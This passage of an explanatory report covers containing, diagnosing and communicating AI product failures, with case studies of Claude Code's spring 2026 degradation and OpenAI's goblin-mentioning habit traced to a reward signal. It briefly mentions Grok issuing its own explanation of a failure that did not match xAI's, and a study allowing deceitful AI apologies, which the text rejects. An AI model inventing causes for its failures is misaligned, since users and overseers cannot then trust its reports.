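requests per hour × faulty share × hours × share that containment misses

With no other containment, this is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 24 × 1 = 240,000. The table compares this with other responses. All the figures are assumed, and the row for switching off a feature also assumes that every fault occurs in one feature that handles 5% of requests.

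| Response | Faulty answers in 24 hours | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback alone | 240,000 | 0 |
| Immediate prompt patch that removes 70% of faults, then rollback | 72,000 | 0 |
| Affected feature switched off after 15 minutes | 2,500 | About 1.2 million |
| Whole service shut down after 15 minutes | 2,500 | 23.75 million |

The shutdown prevents 237,500 more faulty answers than the rollback alone, but it also withholds about 23.5 million good ones, or about 99 for every faulty answer prevented. That would be a poor trade for a product that suggests recipes, but it could be worthwhile if the faulty answers tell people to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

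Switching off only the affected feature prevents as many faulty answers as a shutdown. It blocks about 950,000 good answers, or four for every faulty answer prevented. It is therefore much better than a shutdown if staff know which feature is at fault. If they choose the wrong feature, customers lose a working service and the system keeps giving 10,000 faulty answers an hour.

The prompt patch is attractive because nobody loses service, but it has to be quick. If staff take two hours to write and approve it, 86,000 faulty answers reach users instead of 72,000. Waiting for legal advice about a shutdown also lets through another 5,000 every half-hour. A company can avoid that delay by deciding in advance when the commander may act alone.

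The figure for the rollback alone may be too high, because it assumes that the earlier version reaches every server only at the end of the 24 hours. If servers switch at a steady rate over that time, users receive about 120,000 faulty answers. The table also leaves out the time before anyone notices the fault. If that takes three days, 720,000 people could already have faulty answers when containment starts, and even an instant shutdown would not help them.

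### Checking that the step worked

After a patch, engineers should rerun the requests that failed, to see whether the patch works, and a sample of ordinary ones, to see whether it has broken something else. If the patch removes 70% of faults, about 30 of 100 previously failed requests should still fail. Rerunning failed requests is much more efficient than checking random answers. In a random sample of 300, even an unpatched system would give only about three faulty answers, so a small improvement could easily be luck.

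A containment measure that passes one test may still fail later, because the model's answers vary and attackers change their methods. Microsoft recommends monitoring the system for a period after each stage of the response and testing it under varied conditions. It also warns that lists of blocked inputs are useful at first but fail as a permanent solution, since attackers learn to get around them.

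Someone also has to remove the temporary measures later. A prompt line that corrects the shop's return deadline today will cause a new error if the shop changes its policy next spring. Each temporary change should have an owner and an expiry date.

### Narrow or broad containment

Published guidance consistently advises companies to prepare and decide who is in charge, but its emphasis varies. CoSAI gives detailed technical steps for different kinds of system, mainly against attackers. Brennen leaves the steps to each organisation but lists nine topics its policy should cover. One is whether to watch a problem (surveillance) or stop it (interdiction). Watching may reveal an attacker's methods but leaves users at risk in the meantime. Kumakaw's four duties concern how people work together and apply whatever the cause of the failure.

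Guidance differs most on how much to switch off. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants organisations to isolate the smallest possible part of a system, such as one data source, and warns that those without good monitoring tend to shut down everything. Virginia's template tells the owner to stop a system or process that is causing material harm. The Japanese approach disrupts the service less, but it requires staff to know where the fault is, and in the first hour they often don't.

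The severity grade can help staff decide how broadly to act at first. For a mild failure, they can start with the narrowest step likely to work and widen it if faulty answers continue. For a severe one, they should start broadly and restore each part once they have evidence that it is safe. None of this guidance includes a measured comparison of the two approaches, so a company has to rely on estimates like those above and on its own rehearsals.

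The Japanese institute also envisions an AI that selects by itself which part to isolate. In the worked example, automatic containment within one minute would let through about 170 faulty answers instead of 2,500. But false alarms would switch off healthy features, and an attacker might try to trigger such alarms. For now, automatic containment seems safest when limited to steps that staff can quickly reverse, such as switching to a backup document.

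US guidance on this was still at the planning stage in May 2026. Raunak and Cihon said NIST would start with two separate projects, one on attacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. A responder investigating the shop's wrong deadline may not know for days whether it came from an attack or from misuse or malfunction, so the shop's containment plan has to work in either case.

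## Finding the cause

After the clothing shop's staff put the right deadline into the system prompt, customers stop getting the wrong one, but nobody yet knows where the thirty-day figure came from. Staff can't safely remove the temporary line until someone finds the source.

### From a complaint to a cause

Investigators usually begin by trying to reproduce the bad output. They resend the customer's logged request, with the same documents and settings, to the version that customers use, because staff often work with a test build whose extra features may hide the fault. One good answer doesn't rule out a fault. If the fault appears in one run out of ten, investigators need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

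Engineers then list what changed before the complaints began, including prompts, documents, filters and servers as well as the model. Users can take weeks to notice a fault, so the list should go back well before the first complaint. If engineers can rerun the failed request on older versions, they can search a long list quickly by testing the version halfway along it, then repeating the test on the half that contains the fault. Six tests are enough to pick out one change from 64. The search works badly when several changes produce similar symptoms, because it finds only one of them and the complaints continue after the repair.

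Comparing affected with unaffected users also narrows the list of possible causes. If customers who use the shop's app get the wrong return deadline and those who use its website don't, the cause is probably something only the app uses. But app customers may ask about returns more often, so investigators should compare people who asked the same question.

The next step is ablation, removing one component or instruction at a time to see which one causes the effect. Ablation can miss a cause that has a duplicate. If a prompt has two instructions to be brief, removing either one may change nothing. Testing every pair of lines in a 20-line prompt would catch this, but it takes 190 tests instead of 20. A harmless line can also look like the cause by chance, so investigators should repeat any test that seems to find a cause.

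Finally, staff apply the fix and rerun the requests that failed. Putting the suspected cause back into a test copy gives even stronger evidence. If the thirty-day answers stop when staff remove last year's folder and return when they restore it, the folder is almost certainly part of the cause.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic needed most of these methods in spring 2026, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. Claude Code combines a Claude model with software that lets it read files, run commands and keep track of a conversation. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three separate changes.

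On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the reasoning sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the change was deliberate, not a bug. Anthropic announced it in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

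The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it when deciding what to do next. It also keeps recently processed text in a temporary cache, so the next request takes less computation. The cache expires after a long break, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and the next message consumes a significant part of their usage limit.

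To reduce this cost, engineers meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The software instead deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reported the seemingly unrelated problem of their limits running out too fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

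The third change came on April 16 with a new model, Opus 4.7, that tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

### Why it looked like one vague decline

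The table shows when each change was in effect. "Some subscribers" is based on Anthropic's release notes, which give a different end date for the lower effort setting than its postmortem does.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning deleted after an idle hour | Length limit in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26 to April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7 to 9 | Some subscribers | Yes | No |
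| April 10 to 15 | Some subscribers | No | No |
| April 16 to 20 | Some subscribers | No | Yes |

A programmer who chose high effort in February and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. A colleague who kept the default setting and often left sessions idle for long periods would have found Claude Code less thorough from March 4 and more likely to lose track of earlier work from March 26. If both posted on the same forum, readers would see contradictory reports of a general decline. Repairs were also hard to notice. When high effort returned on April 7, the colleague's sessions would still have lost their reasoning after a long idle period.

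Anthropic could rule out the models themselves early, because customers who called the same models directly through its API (the interface that other companies' software uses) were unaffected. The fault had to be in the software around the models. Many of Anthropic's staff used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated experiment on that build made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. A change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. An automatic test that runs without an hour's pause would never have triggered it.

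The bug had also passed several human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Engineers later gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automatic reviewer to test whether it could have caught the bug. With Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found it, but with the older Opus 4.6 it did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer that objected to every change would also have flagged this one.

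Anthropic's engineers found the effect of the length limit through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than they had before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Among many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it might do more or less harm in a different prompt.

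### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, describes the investigation, which took longer partly because the habit seemed harmless at first.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include those in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of goblins may still have been very few if the word was rare to begin with, and OpenAI did not consider the figures especially alarming.

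Mentions of the creatures rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo reports that some users said "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked again and found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a system prompt that told the model to use playful language and not take itself too seriously.

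### A 78-fold difference

The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

| | Responses | Mentions of "goblin" | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy setting | 25,000 | 2,001 | 80.0 |
| All other responses | 975,000 | 999 | 1.02 |

The rate was therefore about 78 times as high with the Nerdy setting as without it. The total cancels out, so the same ratio follows directly from the percentages:

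(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Dividing 66.7 by 2.5 gives only 27 because it compares the Nerdy setting with the average for all responses, which the Nerdy responses themselves raise. The comparison counts mentions rather than responses, so an answer that mentions goblins ten times counts ten times.

A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance in a product with so many users. It also counts against the idea that the models were only repeating an internet trend, which should have spread more evenly across settings. But it doesn't show why the models mentioned these creatures more often in the Nerdy setting. The prompt asked for playful language, and mentioning goblins may have been how the model followed that instruction. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI could have tested both explanations by giving the model the same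 questions with and without the Nerdy prompt.

Neither explanation would account for the remaining third of the mentions, which occurred without the Nerdy setting, or for the rise from one model to the next. To explain those, OpenAI had to examine how it had trained the models.

### The reward behind the habit

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

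This is much better evidence of a cause than the 78-fold difference. The answers came from the same tasks, so an interest in fantasy games can't explain the gap. The 76.2% figure shows how consistently the reward favoured the creatures, but not by how much.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared without that prompt. It tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 80 to 160 per 1,000 responses with the prompt, they would also have roughly doubled without it, from about 1 to 2. This suggests that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the model's general style. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without it, would test this more directly, but it could be expensive,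 and OpenAI's post reports no such test.

The habit could also spread through reused training data. Developers often use a model's own answers as fine-tuning examples. If some of those answers mention goblins, the model learns to mention them more often, and its new answers may become examples too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

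OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off.

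When OpenAI employees noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company added a stopgap instruction forbidding the model to mention goblins, several other creatures, or animals in general unless they are clearly relevant. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes an Ars Technica report that the instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words.

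### Reversing a change and retraining a model

Once Anthropic knew that the length limit was reducing quality, it could delete that line, and the next answers no longer followed it. Fixing the deletion bug required correcting the software but not changing the model. Most of the time spent on faults like these goes into finding the cause, and a good record of changes can shorten the search considerably.

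A record of recent changes is less useful for tracing a trained habit, because the cause may be a reward that developers chose months before the release. Finding the cause also doesn't remove the habit from models that have already learned it. OpenAI could correct the reward and the data for future training, but for GPT-5.5 it had to rely on an instruction, which works only in products that include it. A Google employee's own agents, which ran on GPT-5.5, kept using "goblin" to mean something like "thing", according to *OpenAI Chases Goblins, Gremlins From Answers*. If the clothing shop built its assistant on the same model, it would have to write its own instruction.

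A company can sometimes undo a trained habit quickly by returning to an earlier model, as OpenAI did in 2025 to remove the worst of GPT-4o's flattery. This was less practical for mentions of goblins, which had been increasing since GPT-5.1. Users would have lost several months of improvements if OpenAI had returned to a model older than that to remove a mostly harmless word.

The goblins were also unusually easy to trace because software can count how often a word appears. No single word reveals flattery or overconfidence, so auditing those habits the same way would require people or another model to grade each answer, and the grader's mistakes could hide the pattern.

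### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some of a company's account against its release notes. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that medium effort became the default on March 4, at least for Max and Team subscribers. But the April 7 entry lists high effort as restored only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who use an API key or another company's cloud. Pro and Max subscribers got it back in the week of April 20, according to a weekly summary from Anthropic. The detailed release notes list this change under version 2.1.117, one version after all three problems were over, according to the postmortem. For Max subscribers who stayed on Opus 4.6, the lower default therefore seems to have lasted nearly seven weeks rather than five.

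Release notes can also leave out the change that matters. The entries for April 16 list dozens of changes but not the 25-word length limit. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic removed the limit. The user quoted the words "short and concise", not the 25-word limit, so both accounts may be right.

Users can study their own records too. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to LeadDev, Laurenzo concluded that Claude had moved from a "research-first" approach to an "edit-first" one. Claw Times reports that Claude went from reading code an average of 6.6 times before each edit to reading it twice. A script that caught Claude stopping too early or avoiding responsibility recorded no violations before March 8, then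 about ten a day for the rest of the month. The lower effort setting could have started this rise, but the deletion bug could not have, because it was introduced on March 26.

Laurenzo also estimated that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had stopped displaying its reasoning and that transcripts on users' computers no longer contained it, which had probably affected the analysis. Another possible cause, Cherny said, was adaptive thinking, a feature introduced on February 9 that lets the model decide how much to reason. Outsiders can't tell how much of the apparent fall was real. The figures on reading code are more reliable, because hiding the reasoning doesn't remove tool calls from the record.

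Anthropic can investigate an individual complaint in ways that users can't. In another post, bcherny described reading five transcripts from one user and checking the company's usage records. Every request had asked for high effort, so the lower default effort setting wasn't the cause. The turns in which Claude made up details, such as a list of software packages, contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suspected that adaptive thinking had assigned too little reasoning to some turns. Five transcripts can't show how common this was, but the postmortem's three causes may not explain every complaint.

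Outside tests can easily mislead. In April, the company BridgeMind announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 on its hallucination benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and took this as proof that Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reports critics' objection that the two tests were different sizes. According to a copy of the article on MEXC, the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, and results on the six shared tasks had hardly changed. But six tasks are far too few to show that the model had stayed the same.

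A more careful tracker, MarginLab, runs 50 programming tasks through Claude Code every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the smallest statistically significant change is about 13.8 percentage points for one day's 50 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks. By similar arithmetic, detecting a 3-point drop would take more than 800 tasks, or over two weeks. The length limit lasted only four days, during which the tracker would have run about 200 tasks, enough to detect a change of roughly 6 points or more. It would probably have missed the effect Anthropic found.

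Motives are harder still to check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made the changes to save it. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said that the faults had specific technical causes and that it never intentionally degrades its models. Lower effort and shorter conversations both speed up answers and save computing power, so the changes are consistent with either motive. Users angry at the slow explanation had little reason to trust Anthropic's account. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, accepted that the software rather than the models was to blame, but relied on Anthropic's postmortem, so this isn't independent confirmation.

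Outsiders could check OpenAI's stopgap for the goblin mentions, but not their cause. OpenAI had published the Codex instructions, and Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins* notes that the prompts for earlier models in the same file contain no such ban. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so anyone with access can run the same requests both ways and count how often creatures are mentioned. This ablation only measures how well the instruction works. Checking whether the Nerdy reward caused the habit would require the training answers and their scores. OpenAI could give an independent auditor a sample of answers to the same tasks, with and without creatures, along with the reward each one received.

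## Telling users what happened

Once the clothing shop's staff know the assistant has been quoting the wrong return deadline, they have to decide what to tell the customers who believed it. Some of those customers can still send a jacket back if they hear soon enough. The staff also have to decide how much blame to accept, whether to explain the cause, whether to pay for losses, and whether they or the assistant should deliver the news. Researchers have tested most of these choices in experiments, usually with one small mistake in a single sitting, and the results often conflict.

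### When to speak

In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with guidance from a chat-based assistant that made mistakes. People trusted the assistant significantly more if it told them about its mistakes than if it made no attempt to repair trust. Telling them early tended to work better than telling them late, but the evidence on timing is weaker.

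Someone building a LEGO car would probably notice a mistake when the pieces didn't fit, so the assistant lost little by admitting it. A company has more to lose by admitting an error its customers haven't noticed. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never learned of the assistant's errors kept following its advice, so a company that cared only about trust might prefer to stay quiet. The better reasons to disclose an error are that customers may still be able to avoid a loss, and that they need to know about errors to judge how much to rely on the product.

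### What to admit

The best-known guide to this choice is situational crisis communication theory, which the communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed for corporate crises in general. Coombs argues that the more the public blames a company, the more responsibility it should accept. People blame a company more if the cause was internal and if it could have prevented the failure. The company should first tell people how to protect themselves, and can then choose among three types of response.

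| Response | What the company does | When the theory recommends it | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Says nothing happened, or blames someone else | The story is a false rumour | Someone faked a screenshot of the assistant |
| Diminish | Admits the problem but says it was minor or hard to control | People see an accident and the company has a good record | A planted page got past sensible checks |
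| Rebuild | Apologises, compensates, or both | The company could have prevented the failure, or has had similar ones before | An engineer connected last year's returns policy |

Coombs also advises companies not to mix denial with the other responses. xAI came close to doing this in July 2025, when Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users and the company later apologised for its own code update.

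The theory is harder to apply to AI failures because often neither the public nor the company knows at first who was responsible. But blame still seems to matter. *Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* links people's judgements of a company's responsibility to anger and empathy, which predict whether people forgive the company and whether they want more regulation.

Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 58 US consumers a news report that named four parties possibly to blame for a chatbot's failure: the company, its customers, the chatbot and the developer. The consumers did not agree on who was responsible. In a second study, 586 people read a story that blamed one of the four for the failure of a fictitious airline's chatbot. The airline then blamed its customers, with or without expressing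 sympathy. When it expressed sympathy, its reputation averaged about 4.3 out of 7, whoever the story had blamed. When it didn't, the average was 4.0 if the story had also blamed customers and 3.5 if it had blamed anyone else.

Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that shifting blame sympathetically can significantly reduce the damage to a company's reputation. But the airline denied responsibility in every version, so the study shows only that a sympathetic denial works better than a cold one. An apology might have worked better than either. The study also didn't test how people react when they discover that a denial was false.

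In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

### Whether the assistant should take the blame

The paper *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, summarised in the consultancy OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, reports two experiments on how an AI should word its apology. Participants estimated weights or scored attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error. It then said nothing, gave a simple apology, or apologised and attributed the error to an internal or external cause.

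The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who guesses 60 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 70 has moved halfway, for a score of 0.5. When the adviser made an error and apologised, reliance fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly repair reliance or people's confidence in its advice. When the task was to estimate weights, reliance recovered more if the AI attributed its error to an external cause than to an internal one.

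*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* seems to find the opposite. In its online study of 37 people, agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things, since people can like an agent more without following its advice. The type of agent may also matter. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, an experiment with 193 people and an investment adviser, found that a human-like agent restored trust better when it blamed itself, while a machine-like agent did better when it blamed something external. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* also describes conflicting results, and suggests that an apology works best when it assigns blame as users expect.

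"External cause" also means different things in different studies. In *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, the AI's external excuse was that the information fed into it had not included similar images. That cause is external to the AI, but the company that built the AI normally chooses that information. The shop could therefore say "We gave the assistant last year's policy", attributing the error to a cause outside the assistant while accepting full responsibility.

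A company's notice to its customers should say only what is true. According to OwnYourAI, the paper allows that a deceitful apology may sometimes be acceptable, for example to keep the user of a navigation aid calm. This would be bad advice for a company's notice, because logs or a later investigation could expose the lie and give customers good reason to doubt the company's honesty as well as its software.

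### Whether to explain the cause

People generally like explanations. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot got the time of a booking wrong, invented a research paper, or suggested nursing and teaching to Alice because she was a woman. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. One type just said "I'm sorry", another explained the cause, and a third acknowledged the effect on the user. Each came with the same correction.

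Overall, people preferred the explanation, and the preference was clear for the booking error. For the biased career advice, they preferred the apology that acknowledged the harm. The explanation in that case blamed stereotypes in the training data, which some people saw as an excuse, and it did not do significantly better than the bare apology. For the invented paper, people had no clear favourite. Many people also valued brevity, and 61% of those who chose the bare apology gave it as a reason.

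The explanation for the invented paper was that the chatbot answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which is a good reason to expect more invented papers. An honest explanation can therefore lower trust, and it should if the fault is still there.

Ashktorab and colleagues' results show which apology people liked best, but not whether any apology restored trust. The study did not compare trust before and after each apology, and every conversation ended with Alice getting a correct answer and being satisfied.

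In an experiment by Konopka and Wiesche, described in TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, 261 people used a conversational agent that made an error. The agent then either behaved like a person, by apologising or asking what had gone wrong, or gave technical help, by explaining its decision or offering alternatives. Both approaches restored stated trust about equally, but significantly more people kept using the agent after the technical help. This may be because technical help, unlike an apology, makes the next request easier.

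Other kinds of information may make little difference. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which it got wrong. Each person got one of three remedies: scores showing the model's confidence, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback. Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered gradually, with no difference between the remedies.

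Trust recovered along a logarithmic curve, so each doubling of the number of correct answers after the error added about the same amount of trust. Going from the second correct answer to the fourth would add about as much as going from the first to the second, and the next equal gain would take until the eighth. Trust also recovered far more slowly than participants' ratings of how reliable the answers were. Participants could apparently see that the model was answering well again and still trust it less because of the earlier error.

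Everyone in the experiment seems to have received a remedy, so the three remedies may have helped equally or not at all, and the correct answers alone may have raised trust. With only about 23 people per remedy, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between them. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may do irrevocable damage, but a single session of 20 questions can't establish that, especially when trust was still rising.

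Apologies and explanations seem to lose their effect when failures recur. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which none of the strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully repaired trust after a robot's third mistake. A company that has already apologised twice for the same fault should probably focus on fixing it.

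The extent of the failure is often the most useful thing to explain. If the shop's customers know that only answers about returns were wrong, they can keep relying on the assistant for delivery dates. The shop can usually tell them this before it knows the cause.

### Whether to compensate

An explanation doesn't repay customers who lost money. Much of the research on compensation involves robots. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, compared apology, denial and compensation, and found that denial caused the most discomfort. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared those three with explanation and silence, and recommended compensation. Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier work in which an apology that acknowledged and explained the failure did more for trust and willingness to return than compensation alone, although compensation may have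 satisfied people more in the short term. A company that has cost its customers money therefore has reason to compensate them as well as apologize and explain the failure.

Compensating the people who lost something is often better than giving everyone a small gift. Suppose the shop's app has 40,000 users, and 400 of them missed a $60 refund because it gave them the wrong deadline. A $5 voucher for every user would cost up to $200,000 and still leave those 400 customers $55 short. Refunding them in full would cost $24,000. But the shop can do this only if it can tell from its logs who received the wrong answer, or if it invites customers to come forward and accepts some false claims.

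To make up for its Claude Code failures, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on April 23, 2026, the day it published its postmortem. This addressed one of the harms, because a bug had probably made some users' limits run out too fast. But the reset only restored what subscribers had already used, so those whose allowance had just renewed got almost nothing. It also didn't compensate people who had already cancelled, or programmers for the hours they had spent fixing bad code.

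### Who should speak

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), people made small talk with a friendly chatbot named Drew, which then told them something false about spinach or sleep. They later learned the truth from Drew, from a web page, or from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry. The study recruited 120 people, though its statistics imply that the main comparisons covered 102. The table shows their average ratings of Drew on seven-point scales and how far their belief in the false statement fell.

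| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs, but people thought better of Drew when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. The ratings do not fully support this, because nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but less when Drew corrected itself.

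The higher trust may also have been unjustified, because the correction was part of the experiment's design and did not make Drew more reliable. One participant nonetheless said it showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their beliefs more when Drew corrected itself, and Sen and Lee suggest that designers build rapport partly for this reason. But rapport may also make the original mistake more persuasive.

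*How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* found that apologies written by an AI in a corporate crisis provoked more negative emotions than those written by a person, although a warm tone reduced the difference. A shop can still put the correction in the conversation where the customer got the wrong answer, and have a named member of staff take responsibility for the mistake.

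Staff should write both messages. A chatbot that explains its own failure may invent a cause, and users may take its explanation for the company's official one. In July 2025, for instance, Grok's post blaming "an earlier model iteration" did not match xAI's later explanation.

### Reactions to Anthropic's account of Claude Code

Three product changes made Claude Code worse at different times in spring 2026. According to Nolan, Anthropic's executives first responded to complaints by saying that the company had made changes to speed up answers and address feedback about token use, and had listed them in its public changelog. In Coombs's terms, this was a diminishing response. The postmortem of April 23 was closer to rebuilding. In it, Anthropic admitted three missteps, said "This isn't the experience users should expect from Claude Code", and promised more openness about future changes. Because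 Anthropic had already had a similar run of faults in 2025, under Coombs's theory it should have chosen rebuilding from the start.

Many users were still angry, and some said that Anthropic had "gaslit" them. Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai complained of paying a lot for a product and then being made to question the quality of one's own work. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Kris Kang of JetBrains, which sells programming tools, said that developers can't tell without notice of a change whether the problem is their code, their prompt, the model or the surrounding tools.

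Some of the coverage went further than the known facts. The table separates the two.

| What happened or what people reported | What commentators inferred | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Several users said they had cancelled | The backlash could hurt revenue and push heavy users to OpenAI | Nobody published a count of cancellations |
| Anthropic first described the changes as improvements | It was implying that users were to blame | Its staff may not yet have found the other faults |
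| The postmortem came seven weeks after the first change | Anthropic had degraded the product silently | It had announced the first change, though not the later ones as clearly |
| The postmortem came out on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | The rival's release prompted the admission | Anthropic had fixed the last fault only three days earlier |

Many users may have cancelled, but growth could easily have hidden the losses. Nolan cites an estimate by the web traffic firm Similarweb that Claude's app had 20 million monthly users by the end of February and that user growth more than doubled in March.

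The sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models" in Anthropic's postmortem probably didn't help. The models themselves had not changed, but Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort. Subscribers use the whole product, so they have little reason to care whether the loss of quality came from the model or from a setting. It would have been clearer to say that the company had knowingly traded some quality for speed and misjudged how users would feel about it.

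One user on X appreciated the postmortem but did not trust that Anthropic had fixed everything. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the effort but called the month's wait "crummy". These reactions can't show how much trust users lost because of the slow explanation and how much because of the bad code, since the same users experienced both.

### An early notice or a confirmed cause

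Waiting to tell users has some advantages. Complaints may have an innocent explanation, and a company that names the wrong cause will have to correct itself. In an attack, published details may also help the attacker. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful, because the faults overlapped and its staff had trouble reproducing one of them.

But a company can notify users without naming a cause. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most value a prompt signal during an incident, such as a status page update saying that the company is investigating. By April 10, Anthropic had fixed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, so it could have given users at least a partial account 13 days before the postmortem. In 2025, it had similarly posted a short notice a week before it finished repairing that year's longest-lasting fault.

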